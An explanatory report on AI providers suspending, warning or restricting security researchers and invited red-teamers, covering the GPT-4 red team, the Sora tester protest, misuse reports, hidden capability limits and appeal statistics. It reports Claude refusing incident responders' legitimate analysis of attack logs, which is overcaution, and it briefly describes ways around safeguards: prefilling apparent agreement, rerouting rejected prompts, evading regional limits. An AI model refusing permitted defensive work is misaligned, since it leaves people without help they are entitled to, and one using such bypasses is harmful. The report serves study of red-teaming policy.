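If AI companies waited for proof of intent before cutting off users, some attacks would finish first. In September, Anthropic announced that it had cut off researchers whose biology work might have helped someone make a weapon. It did not know whether they meant any harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, but it decided that they had given it enough reason to act by getting around its regional restrictions and hiding the purpose of their work. Concealment is a better reason for suspicion than the subject of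 a prompt. In the cyber cases, by contrast, rfrisch and others had explained their purpose to OpenAI, though an attacker could give the same explanation.

It is also impossible to tell from the complaints how often providers make mistakes. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so a few dozen angry posts are consistent with a very low overall error rate. The rate could still be high among security professionals, who are a tiny fraction of customers.

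Critics usually object that the restrictions burden only honest users. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. As techtipsy points out, criminals can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. The Talos logs are partial evidence against the objection, because some criminals evidently prefer the leading products, and a ban at least slows them down. The objection grows stronger as downloadable models improve.

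The restrictions can also hinder people responding to an attack. 新智元 recounts that when an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff first tried to investigate with Claude. Claude refused many of the requests because its safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack. They instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions. This also kept the stolen credentials and attack data in-house.

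A provider can more easily justify acting on suspicion than refusing to explain its action afterwards. sergeykomlev asked OpenAI to tell developers which request had caused a warning, which rule applied and what looked wrong, but did not ask it to weaken its protections. Naming the exact request could help an attacker learn what the classifier flags, but naming the rule would reveal much less and could help a developer write a better appeal. A staff member promised to pass on the suggestion and said there was no timeline.

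## Invited testers who lost access to unreleased OpenAI models

AI companies also ask outsiders to test unreleased models. Unlike ordinary customers, who get access by accepting published terms, these testers are chosen by the company, which also decides what they may say about the model and when their access ends. Ending that access does not enforce a public usage policy, so the company need not name a violation or offer an appeal.

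Invited testers may do what those policies forbid. Murgia (2023) reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had asked an eclectic mix of people to "adversarially test" GPT-4 before its release by posing probing or dangerous questions. Their alarming findings about chemistry allowed OpenAI to block such answers before the public got the model.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

In August 2022, OpenAI gave some customers a preview of the model it later called GPT-4. One was Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI and had given OpenAI useful feedback before. Nathan Labenz of Waymark found the model so much stronger than any public model that he asked to join a safety review. OpenAI invited him onto its red team. Critics say this kind of invitation favours people already close to a company.

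Labenz told the story in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He gave a longer account on his own podcast, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, included that recording in an episode of its show.

By his account, only half of the red team's roughly 30 members were engaged, and most members knew little about getting good results from a language model. He worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay, though he heard that others got $100 an hour.

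OpenAI had trained the first version only to satisfy the user, and it refused nothing. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the field down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in AI, named some, and gave reasons for each. OpenAI later supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse "all the unsafe categories". That version refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible until Labenz added a few words to make it look as though the model had already agreed to help. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the failure, and he offered them screenshots.

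Labenz supported the release of GPT-4 because he thought it too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He worried about its successors because the models seemed to be improving faster than OpenAI's control over them. He asked what conditions GPT-4 had to meet before release and what the company would do if it could not control later models. The staff said they had a plan but could not describe it. He then warned them that he might have to tell someone more senior, and they neither encouraged him nor told him not to.

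He first consulted a few friends in AI safety, who had heard only rumours about the model. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and promised to look into his concerns.

Soon afterwards, the people running the red team called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him. They told him, as he recalls in the essay, that it was for "talking to people outside of OpenAI". Another tester he had consulted had reported him. The board member then wrote that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally.

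The reason Labenz was given was a breach of confidence, not the safety concern. The board member he spoke to was hardly an outsider, but the friends he spoke to were. OpenAI had good reason to keep GPT-4's abilities secret, because rivals who learned of them might have worked faster. Labenz believes the tester who reported him feared this. He also admits he "skirted" an instruction not to run benchmarks by entering the questions by hand, and the results helped him judge how strong the model was. His essay does not set out the terms he had accepted, so it is unclear whether talking to his friends broke them.

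OpenAI's treatment of Labenz is harder to defend where it concerns the board. According to Labenz, OpenAI staff told the board member that he was not to be trusted. OpenAI could have ended his access to the model and still let her hear the rest of his findings. Instead, she lost an independent source on a model she had not tried and had to rely on the staff whose work he was criticising.

Labenz reports only private replies from OpenAI. ChatGPT came out weeks after his removal, with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen, and he emailed the team to say he was reassured. He later advised the team to tell testers more, because some might become "radicalized" if they saw such a model and heard nothing about the plans for it. The team answered that it had learned a lot from the first programme and would do some things differently. He mentions no apology or invitation to return.

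He could still use OpenAI's public products, and he kept rerunning a prompt he had submitted as a red-teamer, in which he told the model to pose as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal information. Every version of GPT-4 complied until a preview released in November 2023, which refused the blatant wording but followed a subtler version. OpenAI already had the prompt, so his removal does not explain why the flaw lasted. The case shows that an invited tester's report may not lead to a fix, although the chemistry findings led to one.

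Labenz gave his account under his own name and had something to lose. OpenAI featured Waymark on its website, and he says he kept quiet for a year partly to protect that relationship. He also praises OpenAI at length in both versions of his story, which makes a grudge less likely. But he was recalling year-old conversations, and he concedes that his memory of the one with the board member may have changed with retelling. He named nobody else involved who could confirm his account. The evidence for his removal is fairly good, but the evidence for OpenAI's motives is weak. His suggestion that the episode helps explain the chief executive's dismissal is speculative, and the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast pointed out that it fit poorly with later reporting that the dispute was not about safety.

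### The artists who opened Sora to the public

In February 2024, OpenAI demonstrated Sora, a model that generates video from written descriptions. It did not release the model that spring or summer, but it offered about 300 artists free access. On November 26, some of them put a page on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora.

The page passed visitors' requests to OpenAI's servers, presumably using login credentials that the company had issued to testers. The artists had shared only their access, although Artnet's *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* describes this as a leak of Sora's code. Goldman (2024) notes in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that a leak of the model's code and weights would have done OpenAI much more damage. OpenAI could switch off access at once, but it could not have taken back leaked code or weights.

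The page went up at about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, according to *OpenAI is at war with its own Sora video testers*, an Ars Technica report reposted by l33tdawg (2024). TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked* reported that it had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. In between, visitors made 217 videos, according to a count that Jake Elwes, one of the protesters, published two weeks later. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* gives conflicting times, putting the leak late on Tuesday and the shutdown on Wednesday morning.

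About 20 artists took part, according to *Washington Post* reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator* says 16 people wrote the accompanying letter. Both figures may be right, because the group added names during the day and some members stayed anonymous.

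In that letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They felt it was instead using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists. They objected that hundreds of people were testing for bugs and giving feedback unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion, while only a few would win the chance to have their films screened. They said they did not oppose AI as an artistic tool.

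Most of the letter concerns pay and publicity, and it reports no flaw in Sora's safeguards. The artists also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. That restriction matters more for testing, because under such a rule Southen could not have posted his film frames without Midjourney's permission.

OpenAI told Goldman that it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". It also said that participation was voluntary, that nobody had to give feedback, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and events. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the testers' only obligations were to use Sora "responsibly" and not to share confidential details during its development, but did not explain what counted as responsible or confidential. None of these outlets quotes a response from OpenAI to the complaint about approving videos.

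Other testers disagreed with the protest. The musician André Allen Anjos told the *Washington Post* that most of the artists were excited to be involved. He also said that a non-disclosure agreement limited what he could say, according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024). His praise is weak evidence because he may not have been free to criticise, though around 280 of the 300 artists had not joined the protest.

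The scope of the pause is uncertain. The protesters said it covered all artists, while Ars Technica reported that it covered all test access. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* reports that external red teamers in nine countries also tested more than 15,000 generations. Their access ran from September into December, so the pause either did not apply to them or ended soon enough for their work to continue.

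OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 9, 13 days after the protest, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). An artist who had lost early access could now in principle subscribe, but demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped creating new Sora accounts. The launch also excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here*.

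None of the coverage gives a date for the return of the artists' free access. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee wrote on December 9, in a post reproduced in Neurohive's *Sora Turbo*, that he had been using Sora for about a week, so some early access was working before the launch. But OpenAI may have given reviewers separate access, so his post does not show that the artists had theirs back.

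In *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, Elwes (2024) wrote that the protesters had knowingly given up their access to the model and to any future OpenAI initiatives, and asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs was not off limits to OpenAI. According to the documentary columnists Cizek and anlen, OpenAI later answered the criticism with promotional screenings of artists' films for industry executives. The screenings gave some artists an audience but also resembled the use of artists for publicity that the letter had condemned.

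### A private concern and an open breach

The artists who protested over Sora broke their terms under almost any reading, since they let strangers use a confidential product. Labenz told a few people he trusted and went to OpenAI's board. Yet by his account he lost his place as a tester permanently, while OpenAI described the pause in the artists' access as temporary.

Most of the artists lost access because of what other people had done. Cutting everyone off was reasonable for a few hours, when OpenAI could not know how many testers had handed over their credentials, but it is harder to justify for longer. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the developer Tibor Blaho found that the page used a fixed set of login data. OpenAI could presumably have traced that data to particular testers and let the others back in.

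OpenAI had to explain the Sora pause to reporters the same day. It could remove Labenz without any public explanation because hardly anyone knew the model existed and he chose not to go to the press. The artists' public breach may have drawn more of an answer than his private warning, but they are not known to have won pay or an end to the approval rule, while Labenz was promised that OpenAI would run later programmes differently.

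Labenz wanted organisations that test unreleased models to write protections into their agreements, and governments to establish that companies cannot cut off red teams "for reporting concerns". Such a rule would clearly have covered his conversation with the board member. It would have covered his friends only if it let testers seek outside advice, which companies would resist because each adviser could leak information. It would not have helped the Sora protesters, who could have published their complaints without giving the public access to the tool.

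## What the public record leaves out

Most of these cases are public because the person who lost access chose to talk about it, while others kept quiet. In their March 2024 proposal for a safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld the details of most of these suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity.

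### Suspensions without names

The paper describes only one suspension, that of Southen, who is one of its 23 authors. It doesn't say how many others there were or when they happened, and it doesn't describe the tests involved. No researcher is publicly known to have described a suspension by Inflection, a chatbot start-up, so the paper's brief mention is the only evidence for that company.

The authors drew on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues who also tested models. They were well placed to hear about suspensions because they came from 13 universities and non-profits, and several had published attacks on commercial models. But they were also arguing that companies should stop suspending researchers, and people outside the group can't check the anonymous stories.

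Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect. It left out people who had decided against safety research, had no access to the models they would have tested, or feared legal trouble. The paper therefore probably understates how many people the rules deterred. The omission matters less for the list of four companies, since someone who never tested a model could not have lost an account for doing so.

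Midjourney's place at the top is harder to interpret. Most of the research the authors knew of was on Meta's Llama models, which people can run privately, or on OpenAI's models. If Midjourney suspended the most researchers even though fewer studied it, it was much stricter than the others. But Southen alone had been banned three times. If the authors counted suspensions rather than people, his bans alone might have put Midjourney first.

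### Why many cases stay private

A researcher who gets an account back has good reason not to complain about the suspension, because the provider can close the account again. Someone who returns under a new email address has even more reason to keep quiet. Longpre and colleagues report that providers also blocked suspended users' credit cards and email addresses, so anyone who described getting around those blocks would be admitting to another violation.

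Researchers may also hesitate to criticise OpenAI in public because they want its support. The same paper mentions free research credits, special access programmes, and a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into its programmes. Invited testers may have signed confidentiality agreements, and Labenz kept quiet for a year partly to protect his company's relationship with OpenAI.

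People with contacts inside a company can also get a ban reversed without leaving a public record. Pliny's ban lasted about a day, and if Pliny had sent the direct message without posting about the ban, nobody else would have known. The record probably misses many quick reversals that stayed private, which makes providers look slower and less forgiving than they are. It also misses people who accepted a ban and moved to another model, so bans look rarer than they are. Nobody has the data to tell which omission is larger.

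People who complain publicly are not typical of everyone suspended or warned, because someone who believes the company made a mistake is angrier and more likely to post than someone who knows which rule they broke. Complaints therefore tend to describe apparent false positives. Journalists then choose people who have an audience, such as Southen, Pliny and log4j. The case of the doctoral student whose research OpenAI flagged was discussed in a forum thread instead.

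Comparisons between providers are also unreliable, because some complaints are much harder to find than others. Many of the 2026 complaints about OpenAI come from its own public forum, whereas the security professional whom Anthropic banned that year wrote about it on a personal blog. Most of the complaints are also in English. Chinese outlets covered the bans over reverse engineering in October and found users whom English-language reporters might have missed, but a tester who complains in Portuguese or Hindi may not reach any reporter.

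### What researchers put in their papers

Research papers should be better evidence than forum posts, because a paper has to describe what was tested. But papers from 2025 and 2026 seldom mention warnings or bans, and those that do give them only a few sentences.

The clearest example is in an appendix to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by the National Research Council Canada on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The researchers measured how fine-tuning (further training on a new dataset) affects whether a model answers harmful requests. After testing open models, they repeated some of the experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 such requests.

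Partway through the work, OpenAI emailed the team to warn that it had flagged their account for generating text for "Political Campaigning". The researchers were almost certain that the benchmark's ten questions on promoting political beliefs had triggered the warning. They could not resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those questions and finished with the remaining 430.

This is better evidence than most of the 2026 complaints offer, because anyone can look up the benchmark and see what the team was sending. If a classifier flagged the questions, it labeled them correctly, since they did ask for political persuasion, but it had no information that a government research body was counting the refusals. The warning also changed the research slightly.

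*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who red-team language models. One of them, identified as P09, said OpenAI had banned their laboratory's API access after flagging it for violating the usage terms. The paper attributes the ban to the laboratory's need to generate and evaluate harmful content for a study.

The paper includes P09's story in a passage about using one model to grade another's answers, a common practice when there are too many for people to read. OpenAI's model may therefore have been the grader rather than the target, in which case the laboratory could have lost access without attacking OpenAI's safeguards. The paper does not say when this happened or whether the laboratory got its access back. One ban among 22 people also can't show how often bans happen, because the interviews were about how people build and evaluate their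 tests.

Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing models they are allowed to attack. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used five downloadable models whose licences permit adversarial testing. This approach leaves no ban to record, but it may reveal less about the models most people use. The paper acknowledges that the compressed versions it used may have had weaker guardrails than closed frontier models. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats possible warnings and suspensions as a practical limit on testing, and compares jailbreak methods by how many requests each sends to the target.

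Even heavy testing doesn't always lead to a ban. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to jailbreak three Anthropic models without the company's authorisation. The paper attributes the runs that ended early to cost and a software bug. But the requests went through another company's gateway, so Anthropic may not have been able to tell who was sending them.

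### Accounts with an unclear purpose

In other cases, the public record includes the suspension but not the user's purpose. On July 25, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

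Some of these people may have been red-teamers, and any who got a usable answer would have found something important. OpenAI had classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it might help people with little education create biological hazards, and its employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. But others may have been curious, writing a novel or planning a murder, and readers can't tell from the coverage which were which. A red-teamer would also have had little to gain from coming forward, since most readers would first learn that they had asked a chatbot for help making a bioweapon.

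Anthropic has published more about the biologists it banned in 2026. Its misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five biology cases, involving work on bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) and toxins.

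In one case in May, a scientist asked for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the plan was to engineer mutations that would make the virus more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, can help people develop vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic blocked the request and later discovered that the researchers were using an outside platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model.

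Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He was worried partly because the work was meant for a military research institute.

The evidence of concealment is less damning than it first appears. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, so hiding it shows only that they broke the access rules. Disguising the purpose of the work is harder to explain innocently, although people whose legitimate requests keep getting blocked also learn to reword them. Military institutes also do work unrelated to weapons, such as studying vaccines. Together, these facts gave Anthropic a reasonable basis for a ban, but they do not establish that anyone was building a weapon.

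Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. That is fair to people who may be innocent, but it means reporters cannot ask them for their side. The suspicion can also become more certain as others repeat it. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who read the report before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

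These biologists were using Claude for their own research, not testing it, so they are not cases in the sense used for Southen or Pliny. They do show how a provider's reports distort the picture, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel examples rather than typical ones. A careless researcher who broke a rule for a mediocre reason is unlikely to appear either in public complaints, where people tend to look innocent, or in a provider's misuse reports, where they tend to look guilty.

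A history of legitimate work also does not prove that a user is doing honest security research. One attacker in the same report, who used Claude to help steal data from companies and extort them, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims.

### A ban over research data

Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, lost access to his Google accounts because of a file, not a prompt. He had uploaded NudeNet, a dataset he was using to test an app that detects explicit pictures, to his Google Drive. Google told him his account "has content that involves a child being sexually abused or exploited", according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

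Google was right about the images, but Russo had not known about them. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 pictures scraped from the internet, and researchers often download it to train programs that detect nudity, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. After a tip from Russo, the Centre investigated and found more than 120 images of known or identified victims. That is roughly one picture in 6,000, which a developer could easily miss. Russo's report eventually led to the dataset's removal from the academic site that distributed it.

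Google compares uploads with confirmed abuse images to find identical or similar ones. Its *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* says this method has a very low false positive rate and reports about 270,000 account suspensions in half a year. Russo's suspension was not a false positive by that measure, because the images were there, but an image match cannot show why someone has the image.

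Google had less room to be lenient than OpenAI had with Pliny, because possessing these pictures can itself be a crime, whereas asking a chatbot about weapons usually is not. Google also reports such material to a US child protection organisation. It was reasonable to lock the account before investigating. The months that followed are harder to justify, since Russo had reported the dataset himself and the charity had confirmed what was in it.

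Google eventually told 404 Media that it had reinstated Russo's account, according to a longer text of *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. It is unclear whether the reporter's questions contributed to the reinstatement. "I tried to do the right thing — and I was punished," Russo said. Other people have probably stored copies of NudeNet online, but few would want their names attached to an accusation like the one Google made against him.

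### Limits that users could not see

Researchers know when they have been banned, but providers can also restrict research in ways that the researcher cannot detect or cannot distinguish from the model's normal behaviour. Longpre and colleagues noted that when a closed system withholds an answer, an outsider often can't tell whether a filter blocked the prompt, the model declined, or the website cut off the reply.

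The Canadian team that received the warning also ran into this problem. Fine-tuning made the open models more likely to answer harmful requests but made GPT-4o-mini less likely to. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added safeguards to its fine-tuning service, whose log showed a check against the usage policies. They approved of the safeguards but pointed out that they could no longer say much about how fine-tuning itself affected safety. Without the open models for comparison, they might have concluded that fine-tuning makes models safer.

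Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. In one paragraph of the 319-page system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that it would use "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests related to advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, and the interventions would be "not visible to the user". When the limits on cybersecurity and biology applied, however, users saw a notice that a weaker model was answering. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

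For a researcher, this was worse than OpenAI's silent switch from GPT-5.3-Codex, which a subscriber could detect from a log. With Fable 5, the log would have listed the right model even when the answer was deliberately poor. Someone comparing Fable 5 with a rival on AI engineering tasks could have published a false result, and someone using it to build an experiment could have spent days looking for a mistake that Anthropic had caused. Only a tiny share of traffic was involved, but the people who make such requests are mostly AI researchers and engineers.

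Anthropic's stated reason was that enforcing the restriction through safeguards avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Secrecy presumably had a further advantage, since violators who see a block know to rephrase the request or use another model. But it also kept honest users from doing so.

The protest began within hours of the release and included AI safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit Fast AI wrote that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, which would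 increase the imbalance of power.

By June 10, Anthropic had reversed its decision to keep the safeguards secret. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said the company would make the safeguards visible. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This addressed Lambert's and Ball's objections better than Howard's, because Anthropic had agreed to tell people about the limits but had not agreed to lift them.

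The critics could object so quickly only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. It would have been very hard to discover by testing, since a weak answer looks much like an ordinary failure. If another provider had a similar limit and didn't document it, affected researchers would probably blame the model or themselves.

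## How appeals work and how often access is restored

Users can appeal only if they know that a provider has acted against them, and it has not always been clear which companies hear appeals. In a paper published in March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic (2025) reported 36,000 appeals for the second half of 2024, so it either opened its process soon after the paper came out or already had one that outsiders could not see.

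### Filing an appeal

OpenAI says that a user who has received separate notices about a suspension and another action must use the appeal link for the one they want reviewed. If this rule already applied in June 2026, it supports the idea that OpenAI reversed only the warning in the doctoral student's case.

The company's list of what to include in an appeal covers stolen accounts and disputed card charges in detail, but it does not mention a client's written permission or a university's ethics approval, which would be the best evidence many testers have. Users who lost access without an email have to contact support instead. Paying subscribers described this happening to them in November, according to *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro*.

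If Anthropic suspends an organisation, a member whose own account is in good standing can log in and click "Request a review". To contest a warning, a user has to send an email. In November, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page said replies were taking longer than usual because of a recent launch and a rise in email.

Midjourney's terms do not mention appeals, but the company has accepted some. In *Blocked from Midjourney due to accessing our services via automation*, an undated post on the forum of the automation company Make, a customer quoted a notice that included a reason for the ban, a ban number and a link to an appeal form. The notice Tim Boucher received in February 2024 had none of these. Midjourney may have added the form later, or it may offer one only for certain kinds of ban. The customer was generating images through an outside tool, not testing the model. The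 customer also knew what accusation to deny, whereas Boucher would have had to guess why he was banned.

### Who decides, and when a decision is final

In its report for most of 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI wrote that a "human agent" reviewed appeals against account terminations. This is its clearest statement about who reviews appeals, and one of its oldest. OpenAI also wrote that an automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, while violations that could end in termination were "typically" the result of manual review.

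OpenAI promises less in its more recent pages. According to *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may" give a user the reasons for its decision and "may reassess" it after an appeal. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can itself lead to action. In June, OpenAI told deactivated users that "our team will review your request", but in the November version of the help page it says only that they can request a review.

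Users' reports from 2026 suggest that software now handles at least some appeals. People who lost accounts in June and November described rejections that arrived within minutes or almost instantly. An employee could read a short appeal in that time but hardly examine months of prompts. OpenAI may have changed its procedure since the 2024 statement, so these reports don't show that the statement was false.

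Anthropic uses classifiers that are versions of Claude for detection and enforcement, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). On its help page, Anthropic tells users who appeal a ban that its Safeguards team "can further investigate", but it doesn't promise that a person will read every appeal.

Neither company explains on its help page whether a decision is final. OpenAI often says in its rejection emails that it is, but sometimes reviews the case again, though users have no reliable way to make it do so. The doctoral student received an automated final refusal and persuaded a specialist hours later. In *Account Deactivated*, a user banned on June 5, 2026 described getting an automated rejection. When a staff member on the forum suggested a second appeal, the user replied that the system would not accept one. The staff member then checked the records, reported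 that the outcome had not changed, declined to give more information and closed the thread.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of bans, appeals and overturned bans on its Transparency Hub every six months. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as share of bans | Overturns as share of appeals | Overturns as share of bans |
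|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while overturns rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain why appeals became so much more likely to succeed. Its new safeguards may have caught more innocent people, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have reversed one large batch of mistaken bans. The share of banned users who appealed barely changed, though it would probably have risen if bans in general had become much less accurate. But if most of the additional bans hit fake accounts, whose owners rarely appeal,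 that could have hidden a rise in the share of banned real customers who appealed.

The definition of a ban may also have changed. Anthropic (2025) described bans in the first half of 2025 as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026, its stated reasons for bans also included breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. The newer wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it does not explain the jump that followed.

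Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by reason or type of user, so readers can learn almost nothing about researchers from them. If Anthropic had wrongly banned 5,000 security professionals in the first half of 2026, it would have been disastrous for the profession, but those bans would have made up only 0.04 percent of the total.

The overturn rate also does not measure how often Anthropic makes mistakes. More than 96 percent of bans drew no appeal. If those bans were mistaken as often as appealed bans were overturned, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. That is probably far too high, since people who think they are innocent are more likely to appeal. The 0.37 percent of all bans that Anthropic overturned is probably too low, because some innocent users give up and reviewers presumably reject some good appeals. A company can also overturn a ban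 out of leniency toward someone who did break a rule, as OpenAI may have done for Pliny.

An appeal filed in December may not get an answer until spring, and it is unclear from the page which period a reversal would count toward. The workload alone makes delays likely. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would require about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

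Users of large online platforms win appeals more often. The European Commission says platforms in the EU have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. But that total also includes decisions about individual posts, which a reviewer can judge by looking at them. Reviewing a ban for hacking may require reading weeks of conversations.

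OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals, though it links to the company's EU reports. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the complaint data are in accompanying spreadsheets, which cover only users in the EU. The listed services include ChatGPT and the developer forum but not the API or Codex, which many of the testers' cases involved. OpenAI also listed warnings under suspensions, so a count of those entries would include people who never lost access.

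### How access came back

Most of the testers who complained publicly tried more than one route, so it is hard to tell what worked. The table also includes people who got only a partial result or none.

| Person | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny, 2025 | Direct message to a contact at OpenAI | Account restored by the next day |
| log4j, 2026 | Public post, followed by press coverage | Account restored after 11 days |
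| Subscriber banned on June 25, 2026 | Forum posts, probably alongside an appeal | Account restored, but on the free plan |
| Developer who had tried o1, 2024 | Not known | Account restored after "weeks" |
| rfrisch, 2026 | Formal appeals | First warning withdrawn, second upheld |
| Doctoral student, 2026 | Trust & Safety specialist, then forum staff | Warning withdrawn, account still locked at last report |
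| xiehysh, 2026 | Formal appeal, then forum staff | Appeal rejected, no later decision known |
| chasepd, 2026 | Formal appeal to Anthropic | No decision after almost two months |

None of these people clearly regained a closed account through the appeal form alone. rfrisch's successful appeal was against a warning. But the form probably does work for some users, since Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in half a year, and very few of those users can have been well known or had a friend on the staff.

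A public complaint seems to get access restored faster. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running AI agents. He posted about it on X, an Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help, and the account was working again within hours, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity* (2026). Around the same time, the security professional chasepd had been waiting on Anthropic for almost two months.

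Steinberger was not known to be testing Claude's safeguards. He had reasons to suspect Anthropic's motives, since he worked at OpenAI and had criticised Anthropic for making customers pay separately to use Claude through OpenClaw. The news site NCT also noted that the suspension came one day after Anthropic launched a competing product. But the notice cited "suspicious signals", which could easily mean that an automated system had reacted to unusual activity. The quick reversal also fits a mistake better than a plan to shut out a rival.

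Fame may be only part of the reason for the difference in speed. Anthropic could see at once who Steinberger was and what he did for a living, whereas chasepd used a pseudonym and did work that resembles an attacker's. But a reviewer can consider these details only after opening the case, and the post on X got Steinberger's case opened.

The person whose second appeal OpenAI's system would not accept wrote, "I don't have thousands of followers to make noise." One public reversal also doesn't necessarily help others in the same position. A week after OpenAI restored log4j's account, *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* reported that the company had not said how many other accounts were affected or whether their owners would get them back.

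Staff on OpenAI's forum are less help with appeals than they appear to be. They can find a ticket and pass it on, but in the threads from 2026 they mostly sent people back to the appeals process or reported its outcome. They helped most clearly by confirming that a complaint was real.

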